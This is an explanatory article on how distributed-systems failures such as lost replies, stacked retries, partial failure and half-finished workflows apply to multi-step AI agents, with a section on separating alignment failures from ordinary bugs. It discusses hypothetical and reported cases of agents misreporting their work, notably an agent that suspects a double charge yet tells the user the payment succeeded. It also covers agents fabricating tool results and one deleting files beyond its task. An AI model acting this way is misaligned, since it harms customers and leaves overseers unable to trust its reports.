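# Which distributed systems failures carry over to multi-step AI agents

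## What an agent pipeline shares with a distributed system

A distributed system is a group of programs that run separately, usually on different machines, and do a job together by sending each other messages over a network. Card payments, airline bookings and online banking all work this way. These systems fail in ways that a single program on a single computer does not, and engineers have worked on these failures for decades. The network can lose a request, or deliver the request and lose the reply. Two machines can also hold different versions of the same record without either reporting an error.

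An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until the task ends. Many of its actions are requests to a service on someone else's machine, for instance to charge a card, send an email or start a software deployment. An agent is therefore exposed to the same network failures as older distributed systems, but Li (2026) points out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that it does not automatically come with the remedies those systems use.

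Engineers commonly divide an agent into the model and the software around it. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) follows this usage and calls that software the harness. The harness sends the model's tool calls, handles errors and manages the model's input. A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as a web search or a payment. A call has a side effect when it makes a lasting change outside the agent, such as a charge, an email or a deletion. The service's tool contract specifies whether a caller can safely repeat a call, read back its result or undo it.

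Li modelled six simulated services on common commercial practice, and their contracts vary a good deal. The billing service accepts an identifier that prevents duplicate charges, and its list of charges is always up to date. The email service has no such identifier and no way to unsend a message, and a search of the Sent folder lags by 120 seconds. One of the social networks offers no way to list posts, so a caller cannot check whether a post went up.

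### One step, from the model to the service and back

Suppose a user asks an agent to charge a customer for an invoice. The sequence below follows the description of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), with a billing service added at the far end.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.
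2. It sends the prompt to the model provider as a web request. Codex keeps these requests stateless, so the harness sends the whole history again every time.
3. The model generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call, here a charge with a customer and an amount. The model produces only text at this point. It has no connection of its own to the billing service.
4. The harness makes the call. For a remote tool this is a second trip over the network, often through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. That server may then call the billing company through yet another piece of software.
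5. The billing service acts and replies, and the reply travels back along the same path.
6. The harness adds the reply to the prompt and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens. In the loop Bolin describes, nothing checks whether the final message matches what the services did.

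Several links in this chain may retry, or send the same request again after a failure. The client library in Anthropic's *Python SDK* waits up to ten minutes for a reply and by default retries a failed or timed-out request twice. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* describes a similar library that retries up to four times. Agent frameworks add their own retries on top of these. Strands Agents' *Retry Strategies* lists a default of five retries when the provider rejects requests for arriving too fast, with waits that double from 4 to 64 seconds.

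These numbers multiply. If a framework with the Strands default ran on top of a library with the Anthropic default, and nobody had switched either off, one model call could produce 6 × 3 = 18 requests. Google's chapter *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a system with three layers that each make four attempts, where one user action can cause 64 attempts on a database that is already failing from overload.

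Repeating a model call mostly wastes time and money, but repeating a tool call can repeat a side effect. Tool calls also pass through several layers that can retry them. AWS's *Retries* describes client libraries that automatically resend a request after a dropped connection. The database company Pinecone does the same after a read timeout, even for requests that write data. According to Pinecone's *Retries and Resilience*, setting the number of retries to zero stops retries for administrative requests, but ordinary data requests over its web interface still get four attempts. The network or a queue below the libraries can also deliver one request twice, and the model above them can respond to an error by issuing the same call again.

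Only that last kind of retry leaves a trace in the model's context, so an agent can report a single attempt when the service received several. Finding out how many times a charge could go out requires checking the retry setting at every layer of the tool path, and some of those layers belong to other companies.

### Why a remote call is not a local call

*A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) is the classic statement of the problem. It defines distributed computing as programs that make calls to other address spaces, possibly on another machine. An address space is the memory that one running program can use. The caller knows only the interface that the recipient supports. Waldo and colleagues argued against a popular plan to let programmers write every call the same way, wherever its target was.

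Waldo and colleagues name four differences between local and remote calls. The first two are speed and memory access. In 1994, remote calls were slower by four to five orders of magnitude, and a pointer, which is the address of a piece of data, means nothing in another program's memory. Waldo and colleagues accept that enough engineering might hide these two differences. They do not think it logically possible to hide the other two, which are partial failure and concurrency, meaning that many callers act at once in no fixed order.

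In a partial failure, some components fail while the others keep running, often without any sign that something is wrong. On a single machine, either a failure crashes the whole application or the operating system detects it. In a network, no component can inspect the state of the whole system and work out what happened, and a caller cannot tell a failed link from a failed machine at the other end.

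Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design for hosted agents in which the harness, the session log and the workspace shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. The engineers could monitor it only through a stream of events, where a bug in the harness, a lost packet and a failed container all looked the same.

Timeouts, when the caller stops waiting for a reply, are difficult for an agent that charges cards. According to Li, the service may never have carried out the request, it may have carried it out but the reply was lost, or the request may still be on its way and take effect later. The agent sees the same message in each case. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe this as a gap between the response channel, which is what the agent sees, and the effect channel, which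 is what happened on the server.

Waldo and colleagues give the example of a programmer who overlooks the gap. An application puts work orders on a queue and crashes whenever the queue times out, so the programmer makes it retry until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but some orders now run two, three or four times because the queue had accepted them before the application stopped waiting. The queue's vendor cannot fix this by improving the queue, because two identical orders might be a duplicate or two real orders. Each request needs an identifier, but the standard interface has no place for one.

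"A Note on Distributed Computing" (1994) concludes that much of a system's robustness depends on the interface between its parts, and that better parts cannot make up for a poor interface. If the same is true of agents, better models will not make up for poor tool contracts. The conclusion may not fully apply, though, because a capable model can do more with a poor interface than a program from 1994 could. For example, it can look up whether a charge exists before trying again.

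Waldo and colleagues used NFS, Sun's own network file system, as their real-world example. NFS kept the interface of a local disk, which had no good way to report that a server was temporarily out of reach. Administrators could pass such errors on to programs, but programs that didn't handle them easily corrupted their files. Or they could make programs wait until the server came back, but then one crashed server froze many workstations. Almost all administrators chose to make programs wait. The designer of an agent harness faces much the same choice between passing an error to the model and waiting.

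The agent products described above again use a uniform call for local and remote tools. In Codex, the model sees a shell command on the user's machine and a query to a remote weather server in the same list of tools. Anthropic's hosted agents call every tool through an interface that takes a name and an input and returns a string. Anthropic chose this design because it makes parts easy to replace. A string can also include a detailed explanation of an error, which the old error codes could not. But tools don't have to provide one, and the model can't tell from "request timed out" whether the charge went through.

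### The ladder of faults

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses "failure" as the study of dependable systems does, to mean a departure from the behaviour a caller expects. A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a bug or an outage. When a tool server fails, that failure is in turn a fault for the agent that called it.

Engineers rank faults by how freely a component can misbehave. The usual order is crash, omission, timing and Byzantine faults, and each class includes the one before it. Andreasson explains in *Fault-Tolerant Systems* that a crash is an omission of every reply, and an omission is a delay that never ends. A design that tolerates one class also tolerates the earlier ones, but it usually needs more resources than a design that tolerates only those.

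In a crash, a component stops. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that when an agent and its workspace share a container, a container crash also ends the run. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales distinguish crashes that callers can detect from those they can't. Anthropic's later design makes crashes easier to detect by running the harness outside the container. The harness catches the crash and passes it to the model as a tool error, and the model decides whether to retry.

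An omission is a missing message, as when a tool server receives a call and never answers. The UNSW notes distinguish a server that fails to receive from one that fails to send. In our example, no charge is made if the server fails to receive the call, but if it fails to send its reply, the charge goes through without a receipt.

In a timing fault, a component does its work outside the expected time. Li tested agents on requests that took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them, by which time it had already received a timeout.

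A component with a Byzantine fault can behave arbitrarily, even without malice, and may give different accounts to different parties. In one case from *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports about agents, the model made up web search results instead of calling the search tool, whereas a crash would at least have produced no false results.

Iannillo and colleagues give some idea of how often developers report each kind of failure. They collected discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and used a language model to sort them by type. Of 14,829 threads about failures, 10,393 concerned an explicit error message, which is the easiest kind to handle because the caller learns of it. Another 1,217 concerned calls that never returned, 233 concerned delays, and about 2,700 concerned output that arrived but was wrong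 or malformed. These counts are a poor guide to how often each failure happens in use. Iannillo and colleagues warn that such threads over-represent persistent faults that developers can reproduce. Developers may also never report a wrong figure that looks right.

### Four shared properties

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, set out the comparison most explicitly. They argue that a team of language model agents shares four properties with a distributed system:

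- Independence: each agent works from its own context and sees only part of the task, as each machine works from its own memory without a global clock or state.
- Communication: agents coordinate by exchanging messages, as machines exchange packets.
- Concurrency: several agents work at once, so one may act on outdated information or overwrite another's work.
- Fallibility: agents stall, invent facts and pass errors on, as machines crash, fall out of step and return corrupted data.

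They study teams of agents and describe problems such as conflicting versions of shared data as absent in single-agent settings. That is true of a single model that only answers questions, but not of a single agent with remote tools, which meets Waldo and colleagues' definition of distributed computing when it calls a service on another machine.

The four properties also apply to an agent that uses a billing service. The service keeps its own records, and the model has access only to what the harness has put in its context. The two communicate by messages. Other customers and employees change the same records while the agent works, and a request may still be running after the agent has stopped waiting for it. Either side can fail while the other continues. The harness usually reaches the model over a network too.

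An agent that ran its model on the user's own computer and used only local commands would fall into what Waldo and colleagues describe as a middle ground, where a program calls another on the same machine and knows something about it.

### Where the likeness is weak

Mieczkowski and colleagues do not claim a perfect match. Machines in a distributed system follow fixed protocols, whereas agents exchange natural language, which leaves room for interpretation. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) measured how much the wording of a description can change what an agent does after a timeout. The safe way to retry was to reuse the original idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service carry out a repeated request only once, but the agents could also see a second, unsuitable key. The model GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was described as "Alternative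 key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key", although the service's rules had not changed. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, got all 40 right, so not every model has this weakness, and the test covered only four tasks. A conventional program would have used the key its programmer specified, regardless of how the other key was described.

A language model can also give different outputs for the same input, because it samples its text. Engineers often restore a crashed program by replaying a log of its inputs, which brings a deterministic program back to the same state. An agent that restarts from its log may choose a different next action. Researchers can reduce this variation but have trouble removing it. Mansoor and colleagues set the model's randomness setting to zero to make runs as repeatable as the provider allowed. Iannillo and colleagues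 fixed the random seeds of their fault injector and still could not reproduce whole runs exactly.

Errors of meaning are harder to place on the ladder. A checksum catches a corrupted packet, and a format check catches a word where a number should be, but neither catches a plausible charge to the wrong customer. Such an error is formally Byzantine, but classifying it that way doesn't help anyone recognise it. The harness also affects whether anyone notices the error. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* reports that the same model behaviour can surface as an explicit failure or a believable wrong answer, depending on how it is handled.

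Finally, a conventional program handles an error by following a branch written in advance, while an agent can improvise. This sometimes helps. In one of Li's test faults, a service has renamed a field in its requests. An agent can read the error and correct the call, whereas an ordinary client would keep failing until a programmer changed it. But an agent can also answer without the tool. In 27 of the 450 runs in which Iannillo and colleagues injected faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with no tool evidence behind it, and in 17 of those it made no tool call at all. The agent also gave such unsupported answers in 21 of the 450 matching runs without faults, so the injected faults were not the main reason.

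## Telling an alignment-relevant failure from an ordinary bug

Suppose a billing service's ledger shows two charges for an invoice that an agent should have charged once. An engineer would usually file this as a bug. AI safety researchers would disagree about whether to call it an alignment failure, which means roughly that the AI did not act as the people it works for wanted. The label affects who investigates and what they change.

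### The narrow view: what the agent was trying to do

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) gives the narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment".

Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying hard to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or fail to notice that an action has a bad side effect, and still be aligned. In one example, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned because they were trying to buy what the person wanted. By the same reasoning, an agent that charges a card twice while trying to charge it once has made a mistake of competence.

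The best argument for drawing the line here is that bad motives and missing knowledge need different remedies. Christiano thinks a broader definition would include problems that are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a similar distinction for a similar reason. It defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake as an AI causing harm without realising it. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line by overloading it, not knowing that the line needs maintenance.

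Sorting failures by motive is difficult because it is hard to tell what an AI is trying to do. Christiano admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and calls his definition of alignment extremely imprecise. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover even an "instinctive" bias learned in training. A learned habit of resending failed payments might then count as misalignment, although it looks like a plain mistake. The urgent problems are also probably not all problems of motive. A well-meaning agent with access to payments can do a lot of damage through ignorance, especially if it runs unattended.

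Even on the narrow view, according to Christiano, an aligned AI tries to find out what its operator wants. It decides whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters against how annoying the question would be. An agent that repeats a payment without checking may have weighed these badly or may not have been trying very hard, and its behavior looks the same from outside in either case.

### The wide view: any unintended harm

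*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents rather than alignment. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. A double charge is an accident in this sense whatever the agent was trying to do. Christiano is also an author of this paper, and the two definitions are compatible because a double charge can be a safety problem without being an alignment problem in his sense.

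Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase but could not list everything else the robot might damage. The designer wanted the box moved "subject to common-sense constraints". The researchers argue for treating such side effects as a general problem, because similar damage is unwelcome across very different tasks. Similarly, few people who tell an agent to charge an invoice would think to add that it should not charge it twice.

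Some recent work on agents uses the word "misalignment" broadly. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies it to a wrong choice of tool, a wrong parameter and an unjustified reading of a vague request. An agent that transfers $30 when the user asked it to request $30 is misaligned in this sense. A double charge could still be missed, since each of the two calls, taken alone, has the right tool, customer and amount.

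The wide view gives every harmful surprise the same label, which does not help anyone decide what to fix. Two papers put the boundary in different places, although four researchers worked on both. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, exclude "general mistakes", such as an agent that means to save a file but clicks Delete, because they expect more capable agents to stop making them. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, count any action with unauthorised or undesired consequences as misaligned, even if a reasoning error caused it. A careless second charge would probably be a general mistake under the first paper's definition and a misaligned action under the second's.

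Ning and colleagues show that people can apply their definition consistently. Three annotators labelled the actions of computer-using agents and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the researchers had created some of the harmful actions by inserting an unwanted goal, such as deleting a file, into an otherwise normal run. Those actions are probably easier to recognise than a duplicate payment.

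### The system view: accidents without a broken part

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the AI's design went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of their categories with real cases and looks for what such frameworks leave out. System safety engineering has a longer tradition of looking beyond the component that seems to be at fault.

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents can happen without any part failing, contrary to a common assumption. A part fails only if it does not meet its requirements. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part met its requirements. Its landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated those signals as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines too early.

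A double charge can happen in the same way, when a client library resends a request as documented and the billing service, given no idempotency key, processes both copies. The customer pays twice even though no component has failed. Leveson defines an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss, including financial loss, so this is an accident. The remedy is a constraint on the whole system, such as never charging twice for one invoice, and a control that enforces it.

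Leveson also describes how the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who normally stayed to check them had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. If investigators had looked no further than the sleeping crew member, the next captain would still have had no light. An agent is in much the same position as that captain when a request to a service times out and the service has no way to look up whether the charge went through.

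The reply to Leveson is that an agent is an unusual part. Its developers have not written down everything it should do, and on Leveson's definition a part with no stated or assumed requirements cannot fail. Companies also run the same model in many systems. If it tends to hide its errors, it will do so in each of them, while a better control protects only the system that has it. Leveson could reasonably answer that the model's tendencies are one more hazard for the controls to handle, but somebody still has to study them to know which controls to build.

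### What a success rate leaves out

Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties, since a chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing toxic waste. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" more broadly but draw a similar distinction. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. Besides the success rate, they measured consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They define safety as limits on how much harm an agent does when it fails.

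They ran each task five times to measure whether an agent gets the same outcome each time. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds every time and one that fails every time both score 1, because the score measures consistency and not correctness.

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

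where severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster. The score can still hide one by itself. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. Anyone comparing agents should look at frequency and severity separately.

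Newer models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low across all 15 models. In the customer service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A language model judged the violations, so these results may include its errors. Rabanser and colleagues do not try to measure value alignment, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

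### Four questions about an incident

The working test below is original to this reference, but it draws on the wide view's focus on unwanted effects, Leveson's on controls and Christiano's on motive.

1. Did the effect lack the principal's current authority?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. Did the overseers receive a true account?
4. Did the agent's own choice contribute, so that its dispositions matter?

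The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The overseers are those who supervise the agent, such as the user or the company that runs it. A disposition is a tendency to act the same way in similar situations.

Authority is narrower than technical permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a cooking assistant that, when asked for recipes, looks up the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. It has access to the records, but reading them does not serve the request. Similarly, access to a billing tool does not authorise a second charge. Authority must also be current, because a principal can withdraw approval before the action takes effect.

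Whether anyone can undo an effect depends on the tool contract and on somebody knowing that there is something to undo. Many billing services offer refunds, whereas the email service that Li simulated had no way to unsend a message.

If the agent never saw the duplicate charge, its report of a single charge is false but not dishonest, and it misleads the overseers just as a lie would. People further along the reporting chain can also fail to pass information on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI had flagged two new incidents as "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later.

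A reviewer can judge whether the agent's choice contributed to the failure by imagining another model in its place, with everything else unchanged. If any competent model would have produced the same result, the cause lies elsewhere. If the result would have changed, the agent's written reasoning may help show why. Jones and colleagues use this written reasoning to separate deliberate actions from slips, but they call it an imperfect proxy because it may not match the reasoning that produced the action.

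An incident is relevant to alignment if the agent's choice contributed to an unauthorised effect or to a false account. Otherwise it is an ordinary bug, even if it was expensive. Either kind is more urgent if nobody can undo its effect. A false account also makes an incident more urgent, because overseers who rely on it may miss other problems.

### One double charge in three versions

A customer owes $200, and the agent has authority to charge that amount once. The ledger ends up with two $200 charges. The service can refund either one and keeps an up-to-date list of charges that the agent can query.

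In the hidden resend, the agent makes one call. A network layer below it sends the request twice, and the service charges the card both times. The agent receives one confirmation and reports one charge.

In the unchecked retry, the agent gets a timeout and retries without checking the list of charges. It reports that the first attempt timed out and the second succeeded.

In the concealed suspicion case, the agent also retries the charge after a timeout. It then writes in its reasoning that the first charge may have gone through, but it doesn't check and tells the user that the payment went through without problems.

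| | Hidden resend | Unchecked retry | Concealed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the second charge lack authority? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, if someone finds it | Yes, and the report gives a reason to look | Yes, but the report gives a reason not to look |
| Did the overseers receive a true account? | No, but the agent had no sign of this | Only in part | No, and the agent had reason to doubt it |
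| Did the agent's choice contribute? | No | Yes, to the charge | Yes, to the charge and the report |

The hidden resend is an ordinary bug that the maintainers of the network layer and the tool should fix. It would be less clearly an ordinary bug if the tool had let the agent supply an idempotency key and the agent had left it out.

When an agent suspects a double charge but reports no problems, that is an alignment failure even on Christiano's definition. The operator wants to know about a possible double charge, and the agent is not trying to give the operator what they want. The case also resembles Shah and colleagues' example of misalignment, in which an AI gives confident answers that it knows are wrong, though this agent only suspects that its report is wrong.

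The unchecked retry is hard to classify because it counts as relevant to alignment under the test, but Christiano would probably call it a mistake if the agent was trying to help. A developer can learn more by rerunning the situation with small changes, such as a larger amount or an explicit warning about duplicates. If the agent starts to check once it has the warning, it probably lacked knowledge. If it still repeats payments without checking, its disposition needs attention.

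*The Shadow Self* (2026) sorts misalignment by source, and its categories roughly fit these cases. The hidden resend is closest to "system-driven" misalignment, where a fault elsewhere reaches the agent, and the unchecked retry is closest to "capability-driven" misalignment. The paper proposes looking for intrinsic misalignment by testing capable agents on harmless requests. If an agent concealed a suspicion in such a test, that would be a good candidate for intrinsic misalignment.

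A benchmark that checks only the ledger cannot distinguish the three versions. τ-bench, one of the benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, grades an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one, so all three fail in the same way.

Real incidents are rarely clear-cut. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The request to renumber pages did not authorize it to delete anything, and whether the files could be recovered depends on backups. The agent admitted the deletion, writing, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." That is a true account of the deletion but weak evidence about its cause, because the model produced the explanation afterwards, for someone who was already angry. A log of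 its commands would be better evidence.

### Whether the distinction matters to the person harmed

A fair objection is that the customer has lost $200 in each version and may not care why. Leveson's definition of an accident also depends on the loss, not on anyone's motives. The company should refund the customer on the same terms in every case and should not use the agent's good intentions as a reason to delay.

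The cause matters more for preventing the next loss. Shah and colleagues group risks by the remedies that work against them. For mistakes, they recommend testing, more capable models and automatic checks on the AI's actions. For misalignment, they add a second line of defence that limits the AI's access and monitors it closely, as a company would with an insider it cannot trust. If every attempt had carried the same idempotency key, the service would have made only one charge in all three versions. But the key would not stop an agent from reporting success while it suspects a problem, and the same agent may also send emails or delete files through services that have no such key.

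The agent's report also affects the customer. After the unchecked retry, a clerk who reads the report has a reason to check the ledger and may issue a refund the same day. If the agent concealed its suspicion, the customer will probably have to find the duplicate charge on a bank statement and argue for the money.

The objection is strongest when there is little evidence about why the agent acted as it did, which will often be the case. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety practice to make severe harm from AI mistakes very unlikely, but by severe they mean harm to humanity as a whole. Their expectation doesn't cover a business whose agents make small, frequent mistakes with other people's money. Such a business can start using idempotency keys before anyone has worked out what its agents were trying to do.

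## Handling a workflow that fails partway through

An agent that books a trip or processes an order takes many steps, and small failure rates add up. Suppose each of thirty steps fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all thirty succeed is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so about 26% of runs have at least one failure. With a hundred steps, that rises to about 63%. For 99% of thirty-step runs to finish without a failure, each step could fail only about once in 3,000 attempts.

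When a thirty-step run fails, the first failure comes around step fifteen on average. By then the agent may have booked rooms, charged cards or sent messages, and someone has to decide what to do about those actions.

Steps in real systems often fail together because they depend on the same network or provider. If the thirty steps always failed together, only 1% of runs would fail. Retries help most when failures are brief and independent. One retry per step would then cut the failure rate of the whole run from 26% to about 0.3%. A retry doesn't help against an expired password, though, and it can repeat a side effect if the first attempt actually went through.

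### Telling a slow component from a dead one

Recovery can start only after the failure is detected. Usually, a monitor waits for a signal such as a reply or a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If no signal arrives within a set time, the monitor treats the component as failed.

Inferring from a timeout that a program has crashed is always a guess, because an overloaded program or a lost message produces the same silence. A longer timeout produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real crash.

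It is harder to tell whether an agent has crashed because a healthy agent can be silent for a long time. Anthropic's client library by default waits ten minutes per attempt and retries twice, so a sub-agent could spend half an hour on one model call without having crashed. A heartbeat from its harness would show that the harness is running, but not that the model is making progress.

Suppose an orchestrator, the program or agent that hands out the work, asks a sub-agent to book a hotel and gets no reply for ten minutes. It marks the sub-agent as failed and starts a replacement. But the first sub-agent is still waiting for a slow model call. When the call returns, the first sub-agent books a room, and the replacement books another. The orchestrator now ignores messages from the first sub-agent, so it reports one booking while the customer pays for two.

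To prevent this, the orchestrator has to take away the first sub-agent's ability to act before starting the second. It can give each sub-agent a numbered permit and have the tools refuse any call that carries an old number. A message telling the first sub-agent to stop is weaker protection, because it may not arrive. Neither measure can stop a request already sent to the hotel.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system that groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction, a set of changes that should take effect together or not at all. The orchestrator closes the transaction once every call in it has returned or been cancelled. If a result arrives after that, Atomix rejects it and aborts the whole transaction. However, an agent that hangs can hold up other work on the same resources until the orchestrator times out, so someone still has to choose a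 timeout.

### Resuming after a crash

Engineers mostly use two methods to resume a crashed program, checkpoints and replay. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the program's state, which the harness loads before carrying on. In replay, the harness runs the program again from the beginning, but for each step that a log lists as complete, it supplies the recorded result instead of repeating the step.

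Both methods restore only the agent's own state. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, going back to a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but does not reverse an email or a booking. A crash can also leave the log inaccurate. If the harness crashes after the hotel confirms a room but before it logs the confirmation, the replay will treat the room as not yet booked. If the harness instead logs the booking before making the call, the replay may skip a booking that never happened. A safer log records the intention before the call and the result after it. An intention without a result then marks a step whose outcome is unknown.

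Steps carried out by the model add another difficulty, because rerunning one can produce a different result. Suppose an agent plans a trip from San Francisco to Berlin, then by train to Cologne and home from there. It books the flight to Berlin and a Berlin hotel, and then the harness crashes. If the harness reruns the planning step, the new plan may start in Cologne. The new route is as good as the old one, so an error check would find nothing wrong with it, but the traveller now holds a ticket to the wrong city and a hotel room for the wrong nights.

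The harness can avoid this by saving every model output before acting on it and reusing the saved output after a crash. If it has to run the model again, it should first give the model a list of the completed steps, taken from the services' own records where possible, and ask for a plan that starts from there. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) notes that changes to models and prompts complicate replay, and an agent that pauses for a week may well resume with newer versions of both.

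### What fault injection finds

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos, a tool for fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose to see how a system handles them. It sits between an agent and its model provider and alters the model's replies. It can replace a reply with a server error or a timeout, empty it, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters or put it in the wrong format. It can do this once, on the first three calls, on every call, or with a 30% chance per call. They tested 65 such configurations on five agent systems with four models.

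The table gives the fall in the share of HumanEval coding problems solved, in percentage points, averaged over the fault configurations.

| System | Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline of planner, coder and debugger | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate between agents | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Coder and executor taking turns | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
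| EvoMAC | Several agents revising their work | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

With every model AgentChaos tested, the pipeline lost at least twice as much as any other design. The order of the other three designs depended on the model. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it lost more than MAD and AutoGen with each of the other models. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that an agent's design determines its robustness and that the four designs rank in the same order whichever model they use.

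A single fault early in a pipeline cut the success rate by up to 84 points, probably because each stage builds on the output of the one before. The fifth system, a single coding agent with tools, lost less than one point, but it was tested on a different benchmark, so its result is hard to compare with the others. An agent that runs its code and sees it fail has a chance to notice that something went wrong.

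Obvious faults did less damage than ones that were hard to notice. An agent can see a server error and retry, but it may mistake a reply that stops a third of the way through for a complete one. Truncation was the most harmful fault in the tests, and the diagnostic methods tested identified it only 4.3% of the time. Garbled text caused a drop of less than 7 points, even though it ranks above truncation in the usual hierarchy of faults. That hierarchy ranks faults by how freely a component can misbehave, not by how much they damage a particular workflow.

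*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern by altering the results of tool calls. The five agent configurations it tested, most of them using small or older models, handled about nine in ten faults in which a tool failed to execute properly, but just under half of the data quality faults.

Model providers normally mark a reply that was cut off at the length limit, and a harness can check for that mark before passing the reply on. A dropped connection may leave no such mark, so the harness should also check that the reply has all the parts the next stage needs.

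The AgentChaos tasks are coding problems and exam questions, so a failed run produces a wrong answer but no actions that someone has to undo. The results show how easily a chain of model calls breaks, but not what effects remain when a workflow fails partway through. Researchers who study those effects have mostly started from work on databases.

### The saga: undoing a trip step by step

A database handles half-finished work by making a transaction all-or-nothing. To do this, it typically locks the records involved until the transaction ends. That is impractical when booking a trip, since no airline will lock its seats while an agent compares hotels. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed an alternative they called a saga. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language model agents.

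A saga splits the work into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step takes effect at once, and each has a compensation, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, which is a later action meant to cancel its effect. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁. Chang and Geng use the trip to Berlin and Cologne as their example:

1. Book the flight from San Francisco to Berlin.
2. Book the Berlin hotel.
3. Book the train to Cologne.
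4. Book the Cologne hotel.
5. Book the flight home from Cologne.

If the Cologne hotel has no rooms, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. It works backwards because later steps depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight. If it cancelled the flight first and then crashed, the traveller would have a hotel room in Berlin and no way to get there. Cancelling everything is a last resort, however, and a traveller would usually prefer another hotel in Cologne. Chang and Geng's design replans only the affected part of the trip after the cancellations.

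A compensation seldom restores the original state exactly. When an agent cancels a hotel room, the hotel may keep a fee. It may also have turned away another guest while the agent held the room, and the cancellation won't bring that guest back.

Some steps have no compensation. Mohammadi and colleagues end their travel example with a confirmation email. If the agent sends that email after the second booking and the fourth booking fails, it can recover most of the money and send a correction, but the traveller may already have arranged time off work. The agent should therefore send the email last, after every step that could fail has succeeded. For the same reason, it makes sense to book whatever the agent can cancel for free first and leave any non-refundable ticket until late, although the price may rise in the meantime.

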